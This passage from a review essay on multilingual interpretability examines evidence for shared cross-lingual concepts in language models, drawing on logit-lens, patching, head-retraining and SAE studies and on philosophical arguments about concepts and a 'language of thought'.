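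The researchers used attribution patching to estimate how much each neuron and attention head affected the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers. They then repeated the calculation backwards to find the earlier components that had influenced the important ones, including at the tokens each head attended to. GPT-4o described the important neurons, and the researchers grouped them under names such as "America" and "capital". Because these are neurons rather than dictionary features, each may also respond to other things.

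Seven of the ten most important attention heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. In the Faris example, one shared head drew on the "America" neurons in English but on the "Canada" neurons in Italian. When the researchers amplified the "America" neurons and suppressed the "Canada" ones, the Italian answer changed to "Washington". They conclude that the model has the knowledge in both languages but the heads route it wrongly in Italian.

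That would be a clear case of a shared concept without the right connection to the output, but the edit doesn't fully establish it. Strengthening "America" shows that the later layers can get from the United States to Washington in Italian, but not that the model had recalled Faris's nationality before the edit. If the "America" neurons were barely active in the original Italian run, weak activation would explain the failure instead. "Toronto" is also not the capital of Canada, so the second step seems to have gone wrong too.

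### Retraining the heads

Sun and colleagues then tried to repair the routing by retraining only the 40 most important heads on 2,000 Japanese questions that the model had answered correctly in English but not in Japanese. They compared this with retraining the whole model and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new questions.

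| Training on Japanese | English | Japanese | Arabic | Average of eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 15.3 |
| Whole model | 12.3 | 22.4 | 13.3 | 15.2 |
| DPO | 15.5 | 24.1 | 13.4 | 16.0 |
| 40 most important heads | 27.4 | 20.3 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| 100 least important heads | 26.7 | 17.1 | 12.7 | 17.6 |

Retraining the 40 heads doubled accuracy in Japanese and improved it in every other language. On general tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points on average, compared with 24.6 points after retraining the whole model and 22.7 after DPO.

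The last row of the table weakens the explanation, though. Retraining the 100 lowest-ranked heads produced about two thirds of the average gain (2.2 points against 3.3). Much of the benefit may therefore come from practising two-step questions while changing only a small part of the model. The improvement in English also supports this, because the model could already answer the training questions in English.

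Misrouting in these heads also seems to account for only part of the gap between languages. Training the 40 heads on Arabic raised Arabic accuracy from 11.6% to 15.2%, still well below the original 23.0% in English. Training them on Hebrew raised Hebrew accuracy only from 8.8% to 10.0%. The remaining errors could come from missing facts, weakly activated features or routing problems that this training didn't fix. Many errors have nothing to do with language, since the model got more than three quarters of the questions wrong even in English.

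### Words without a close translation

The concepts so far have equivalents in every language, but some words don't. Hindi has one word for a father's elder brother ("tau") and another for his younger brother ("chacha"), while both are "uncle" in English. A model could still represent "tau" with shared features by combining those for "uncle", "father's side" and "older", all of which could be active in English too. The difficulty would then be turning the combination into the right Hindi word.

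Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, tested whether models can use family words like these in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. They asked the models to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations to a relative, such as "my father's elder brother", and checked whether the right word appeared. They also gave two of the models multiple-choice questions about the same relationships. GPT-OSS-120B chose the right word in 91% of the questions but used it in only 36% of its greetings and invitations. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 78% and 24%.

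This pattern could mean that the model represents a concept but doesn't connect it to its output. It could also reflect partial knowledge, because a multiple-choice question shows the answer, and the wrong options weren't deliberately chosen to be close in meaning. A model that knows only that "tau" means some kind of uncle could often pick the right answer by elimination, so Pardasani and Singh don't treat the gap as proof that the models know the words.

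Some of the errors have a simpler cause, which is the use of the wrong script. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all 162 of its answers to the fully specified Korean prompts in Latin letters instead of the Korean alphabet, so they all counted as wrong, whether or not the word was right. Other errors suggest that common words displace rarer ones. GPT-OSS-120B used the Hindi word for a father's mother when asked about a mother's mother. In Hindi, its accuracy was 90 points higher for relatives on the father's side, but in Korean it was slightly higher for those on the mother's side.

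More direct evidence about internal representations comes from emotion words. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, studied models trained on Korean and English. They placed each word in a short sentence ("I am X") and looked for the word in the other language with the most similar activation. Words without a single-word translation had a weaker match than words with one in 94% of comparisons from Korean to English and 97% from English to Korean.

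These percentages come from 4,000 versions of the analysis in each direction. The versions all reuse the same 19 Korean and 27 English words, so they aren't independent. Most of the activations came from the first or last layers, where languages usually share least. The weaker match shows that no single word in the other language is as close, but the words could still share features in the middle layers. To test that, researchers could compare the features for a word like "tau" with those for the English phrase "father's elder brother".

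Studies disagree about whether cultural knowledge relies on neurons shared across cultures. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports neurons tied to individual cultures, mostly in the upper layers, and none common to all the cultures tested. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports both general and culture-specific neurons, in the early and middle layers. Disabling the general neurons clearly reduced scores on cultural questions but had little effect on ordinary language tests. The two studies select neurons differently, so they may have found different parts of the same system.

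Models can also recall knowledge about a culture less reliably in English than in the local language. In *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026) had models compare their own answers to cultural questions across languages, pick the most reliable ones and train on them. This improved performance on the English questions by 5% on average. Since the training data came from the models themselves, they probably already had some of the knowledge but didn't use it when asked in English.

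More sharing is not always better, because some questions should have different answers in different languages. Someone asking in Japanese which emergency number to call probably needs a different answer from someone asking in French. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han and Agrawal (2025) found that methods for making representations more alike across languages improved the transfer of facts, but made answers less suited to the local culture in all six languages they studied. Steering worked best at different layers for factual transfer and cultural fit, and steering those layers separately balanced the two better.

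## English bias or abstract concepts

A feature that is active in many languages could represent an abstract concept, or an English word into which the model has in effect translated words from other languages. Overlap counts can't distinguish these possibilities. If a model turned the French "petit" into "small", found the English opposite and translated the answer back, its middle layers would contain the same features for the French and English prompts. Researchers have defended three main positions: models work in English internally, they work with concepts that lie closer to English than to other languages, or they use multilingual features with English as the default output.

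### Reading words out of the middle layers

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, looked for English inside Llama 2 with a method called the logit lens, which treats a middle layer as though it were the last one. A model normally scores each possible next token by comparing its final activation with an output direction for that token. The logit lens makes the same comparison early:

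score of a word at layer L = (normalised activation at layer L) · (output direction of the word)

A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

About 90% of Llama 2's training text was English and 0.13% was Chinese. The researchers wrote prompts with one obvious next word, such as a request to translate the French "fleur" ("flower") into Chinese. They used 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so they could compare the two probabilities. In the first half of the layers, neither word had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it only near the final layer.

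Although this looks like translation through English, Wendler and colleagues concluded only that the model works with concepts, and that these concepts are biased towards English. They drew this weaker conclusion because they also measured how closely an activation lines up with the output directions of words in general, relative to a typical output direction. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, this alignment stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as Chinese took over. Much of a middle-layer activation is therefore information that the lens can't detect, such as context or the language to write in.

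The lens can also exaggerate a small bias. Suppose an activation for largeness gives "large" a score of 30 and the French "grand" a score of 25. The French score is only a sixth lower, but softmax depends on the difference between scores, so "large" gets more than 99% of the two words' combined probability.

### English words before French ones

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make the stronger claim that models make their key decisions in a space centred on English. They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in an earlier layer. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before "eau", "lac" and "soleil". No English equivalent appeared before the grammatical words "du" and "le".

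For Mandarin, 71% of words had an English stage in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the model with the most multilingual training. Nouns and verbs generally had an English stage more often than words such as prepositions and articles.

Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards a topic, such as animals, while the models wrote in a language other than English. Steering directions calculated from English sentences worked best, even better than directions calculated from the language the model was writing in. They argue that if concepts were independent of language, directions from every language should work about equally well.

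An advantage for English directions doesn't necessarily mean that the model works in English. A model usually processes English best, so English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of a direction that all the languages share. Dumas and colleagues improved their results by averaging a concept over several languages, which also suggests that estimates from a single language are noisy. Comparing English directions with averages over several other languages would help test this explanation. If the averages were as effective, the English advantage would be only weak evidence that the model works in English.

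Another of their experiments is easier to reconcile with shared concepts. They took the activations for "the capital of Canada is" in English and in Dutch and mixed them in different proportions:

mixture = α × (Dutch activation) + (1 − α) × (English activation)

Across such mixtures, accuracy stayed roughly between that of the two languages, while the language of the answer changed. The models tended to answer in English, as expected if the fact is shared across languages and English is the easiest language to produce.

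### English as the default output

Lindsey and colleagues take the third position, based on the antonym graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In these graphs, the shared "say large" features often have stronger direct connections to English words than to their French or Chinese equivalents.

The feature for an English quotation mark seems to favour English by double inhibition, meaning that it suppresses a feature that would suppress the English answer. The feature it suppresses most strongly makes words for "large" more likely in Romance languages, such as "grand" in French, and less likely in other languages, especially English. Suppose the shared features give "large" a score of 5 and "grand" a score of 3, and the Romance feature adds 4 to "grand" and subtracts 3 from "large". With the Romance feature active, "grand" scores 7 and "large" scores 2. When the English quotation feature switches the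 Romance feature off, "large" scores higher, 5 to 3, although nothing has directly promoted English.

This account can explain the logit-lens results without assuming that the model translates into English. The lens measures how strongly an activation would promote each word directly. If a shared feature has stronger direct connections to English words, the lens will show English until later features add the signal for French or Chinese. The evidence for these connections is narrower, since it comes from one model and a small set of prompts.

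*Language Defaults Before Content* looks for an English default in three other models using activation patching. The researchers picked passages that a model translated well in one direction but badly in another, then copied the last token's activation from the good run into the bad one. For comparison, they copied in activations from unrelated passages and activations averaged over many passages.

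In Gemma-3-4B, copying an activation from a run that was translating into English switched the output to English from about layer 16, whichever passage the activation came from. Content began to carry over one layer later. In a four-choice reading test, copying the activation for the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying from a different question never did much better than guessing. For most other target languages, copying switched the output language only at layers 22 to 24, and less reliably. The order was the same in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

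The researchers describe the first stage as a default English signal, but every activation that caused the switch came from a prompt asking for English. The experiment therefore shows that a request for English takes effect earlier than a request for another language, such as Hindi, but not that a model asked for Hindi first prepares to write English. A logit-lens check, which changes nothing in the model, supports the same order but has the weaknesses described above.

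### Which findings really conflict

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied three methods to the same activations and got three different answers about which language the model was using. The last column of the table gives a likely reason.

| Method | What it measures | What may tilt the result |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Which words the activation would favour if the model skipped its later layers | Stronger direct connections to English words favour English |
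| Tuned lens | The same, after a learned correction for each layer | The correction learns to imitate the final layer, which favours the output language |
| Clustering | Which language's typical activations this one most resembles | The clusters come from text in each language, which favours the input language |

The gap between the logit lens and clustering was clearest in models such as Llama 3.1. On exam questions in languages other than English, the logit lens still gave English a large share of the probability between half and three quarters of the way through the model, while clustering already favoured the question's own language. The two methods also agreed poorly throughout the training of OLMo-2 and Apertus.

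The English bias depends on the model as well as the method. When Bayazit and colleagues used one method on translations between languages other than English, Llama 2 gave English words much more probability than Aya-23 did, and Apertus gave them even less. The researchers can't say which method is right, because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly.

All three methods could be detecting parts of the same activation. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) separates these parts in NLLB-200, a model that translates between 200 languages. For single words, the concept accounted for 44.7% of the variation in activations, and a constant shift for each language accounted for 25.7%. After the researchers subtracted the shifts, the distance between concepts rose from 1.15 to 2.46 times the distance between translations of one concept. A clustering method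 would pick up the language shift, and an overlap test would pick up the shared concept. The remaining 30% or so of the variation could include both noise and meanings that differ between languages. NLLB-200 was trained specifically to translate, so a general language model may have a less orderly structure.

Findings about grammar also seem to conflict. Schut and colleagues found no English stage for most grammatical words, while Brinkmann and colleagues found grammatical features common to many languages. These findings can both be true, because a feature for "plural" isn't an English word, so there is no reason to expect a logit lens to show it as one.

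Harrasse and colleagues found multilingual middle layers in a model trained without English, which conflicts with the claim that models need English as an internal language. They call the shared representation a "pivot language", a term other researchers use for English. Schut and colleagues cite logit-lens studies in which models trained heavily on Japanese favoured Japanese, so the bias seems to follow the main training language.

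Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models share more between languages, the reverse of Anthropic's claim. They base this on Gemma and Mixtral having more English stages than Llama-3.1-70B. This is weak evidence against Anthropic's result, because Aya had the fewest English stages despite having half as many parameters as Llama. The four models also had different training data, and passing through English words is not the same as sharing features.

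English bias also appears in the text models write. *I play of the cello* (2026) cites studies in which models overused English-like vocabulary and syntax in other languages, and preferred English word order even where the order is free. These patterns could come from English-leaning concepts or from the final choice of words, so they are consistent with all three positions.

### From a shared feature to a concept

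A shared feature that is not an English word might still not be an abstract concept. The best evidence that some shared features are concepts comes from the antonym experiments. The shared features there didn't depend on spelling, the researchers could change the operation, operand and language separately, and these edits changed the model's answers.

Overlap on translated paragraphs is weaker evidence because the unrelated paragraphs in the baseline differ in topic as well as meaning. A model could fail to represent what an argument about physics claims and still activate the same physics features in both languages. A stricter baseline would use texts with the same topic and names but a different meaning, such as "The bank sued the airline" and "The airline sued the bank".

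The dictionary can also understate or overstate how much languages share. It can split a concept into narrow features, or leave a general feature inactive wherever a more specific one covers the case, which researchers call absorption. An "animal" feature might then be inactive on texts about dogs, although the model still represents dogs as animals. A dictionary could also merge two directions that the model uses separately, making two languages appear to share a concept when they don't.

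*Language Defaults Before Content* gives an example of an SAE dictionary missing something the model uses. In Gemma, copying activations or adding their average difference at the layer where the switch began put 76–97% of outputs into English. Editing the SAE features that the researchers had linked to the languages put only 0–5% into English. For closely related languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, SAE features captured the difference well, but changing them at the last token didn't change the language. A single direction can therefore control a model without matching a few dictionary features, and a clear feature may have no effect where researchers edit it.

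### What philosophers would require

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make the main philosophical argument that uses this evidence, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from the view that understanding something means grasping how its parts or appearances are connected. On this view, a concept connects them by bringing many descriptions of one thing under a single representation. Some features also represent one thing across different phrasings, languages and images, so a model that forms them has what Beckmann and Queloz call a functional analogue of conceptual understanding.

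The main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. It activates on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. It is also specific to this bridge, since it activates most strongly only when the bridge is present, whereas a feature for bridges in general would also activate strongly on other bridges.

Beckmann and Queloz consider the objection that the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude merely correlates with the bridge. According to this objection, any system that predicts text efficiently will have internal variables that track things in the world, and tracking the bridge doesn't make a variable about the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a representation must also have a causal role in the system's successful behaviour. When Anthropic researchers set the feature to ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.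 This shows that the feature affects what the model writes but, like other extreme edits, reveals little about its role at normal strength.

It must also be possible to apply a concept wrongly. A thermometer that reads 30 degrees on a cold day is wrong because its function is to indicate temperature. Beckmann and Queloz draw on the argument that training also gives features functions, by selecting the ones that help. If a feature's function is to represent the Golden Gate Bridge, activating it for the Brooklyn Bridge is a mistake.

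It is hard to say what the feature's function is. Training rewards correct predictions of text, so its function might be to prepare the model for words that tend to follow mentions of the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz accept that a model learns a distinction only if doing so improves prediction, and compare this with the pragmatist idea that we should judge a concept by its consequences. A philosopher who thinks concepts need a connection to the world beyond text would find this account less satisfying.

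*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a different problem, which is that a feature can mark something without being a concept of it. A person can flatter others without having the concept of flattery. Similarly, a feature that is active whenever a model flatters a user, in any language, might help produce flattery but have no role when the model reasons about flattery.

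Whether two languages share a concept also depends on what gives a word its meaning. If the meaning of "king" is a combination of features such as "royal" and "male", two languages share the concept when they use the same combination. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* instead defends holism, the view that a word's meaning in a model depends on its relations to other words. Two models can then represent the same meaning with different directions, as long as the word has the same neighbours in both.

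On that view, *Double Trouble* is evidence against fully language-neutral concepts. It aligned bilingual and English-only models using 3,000 common words, then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell on 50 scales, such as red to white, where the position of "wedding dress" could depend on the cultures in the training text. In all 32 comparisons, adding a second language moved the English concepts by more than the usual difference between two English-only training runs. Translations could still activate the same feature in a bilingual model, even if learning the second language had changed what that feature is related to.

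### Is there a "language of thought"?

Anthropic wrote in its plain-language summary that Claude "sometimes" thinks in a conceptual space shared between languages, and that this suggests "a kind of universal 'language of thought'". The phrase comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) summarises his hypothesis as the view that thinking is computation on structured, language-like symbols, often called mentalese.

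A shared vocabulary isn't enough for a language of thought, or mentalese. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) explains that mentalese, like sentences, might have meanings built from parts and allow conclusions to follow from premises. "The bank sued the airline" and "The airline sued the bank" contain the same concepts, but only the first implies that the airline was sued. A list of the features active in each sentence could be identical. The antonym experiments are stronger evidence because they show the model applying one operation to different operands, but they don't show whether it can build larger structures in the same way.

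Evidence from reasoning tasks is more favourable. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports four experiments and concludes that models can learn logical concepts, combine them into rules and revise the rules to fit new examples. The researchers argue that some models have a language of thought, if having logical concepts is part of what defines one. However, the models matched human learning better than symbolic programs with built-in logical concepts did, so the result is also consistent with a kind of thinking quite unlike Fodor's.

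More recent work from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, identifies a small set of internal representations linked to words that the model might say now or later. When these were suppressed, a model could still write fluently but performed poorly on more complex reasoning. The paper finds these representations with the Jacobian lens, which estimates an activation's average effect on later output across a thousand prompts. Unlike the logit lens, it does not assume that every layer uses the same directions as the final layer.

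These representations seem closer to a language of thought than a list of active features does, because the model can recombine them for different tasks. But the lens is built to find directions linked to single tokens, so it would find word-like units whether or not the model also uses concepts that have no word. If the thousand prompts were mostly in English, the lens might also be biased towards English words. Averaging over equal amounts of text in each language, then running the lens on translated prompts, would better test whether the contents are shared across languages.

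Anthropic's evidence therefore supports the claim that the model has concepts shared across languages and can recombine some of them. "Language of thought" is a stronger claim, and there is much less evidence for the structure it requires.

### A stronger test

Researchers could test whether shared features represent concepts or English words by using a distinction that English doesn't make. French, German and Spanish each have one verb for knowing a fact ("savoir", "wissen", "saber") and another for being acquainted with a person or place ("connaître", "kennen", "conocer"), while English uses "know" for both. Researchers could look for features that separate the two meanings in French and Spanish, then use them to change the verb that a model chooses in German. They could also test the features on sentences with the same people and places but other verbs, to check whether the features respond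 only to what follows the verb. If using the features changed the German verb as intended, they would be very unlikely to represent the English word "know".

A second experiment would test whether shared features support inference. Researchers could find the parts of the activation that represent who did what in a sentence such as "The bank sued the airline" in one language, swap the roles in another, and ask the model several questions. If the model represents the event in a shared structure, one edit should change the answers to both "Who was sued?" and "Who went to court as the accuser?" If the edit changed only the next word, that would suggest the feature mainly helps the model choose words.

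Negation would suit this approach too, because adding "not" changes what a sentence implies but not its topic or the names in it. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) tests whether editing negation in one language affects another, using both SAE features and ordinary directions. Testing such edits with questions about what a sentence implies would check more than whether "not" appears in the translation.
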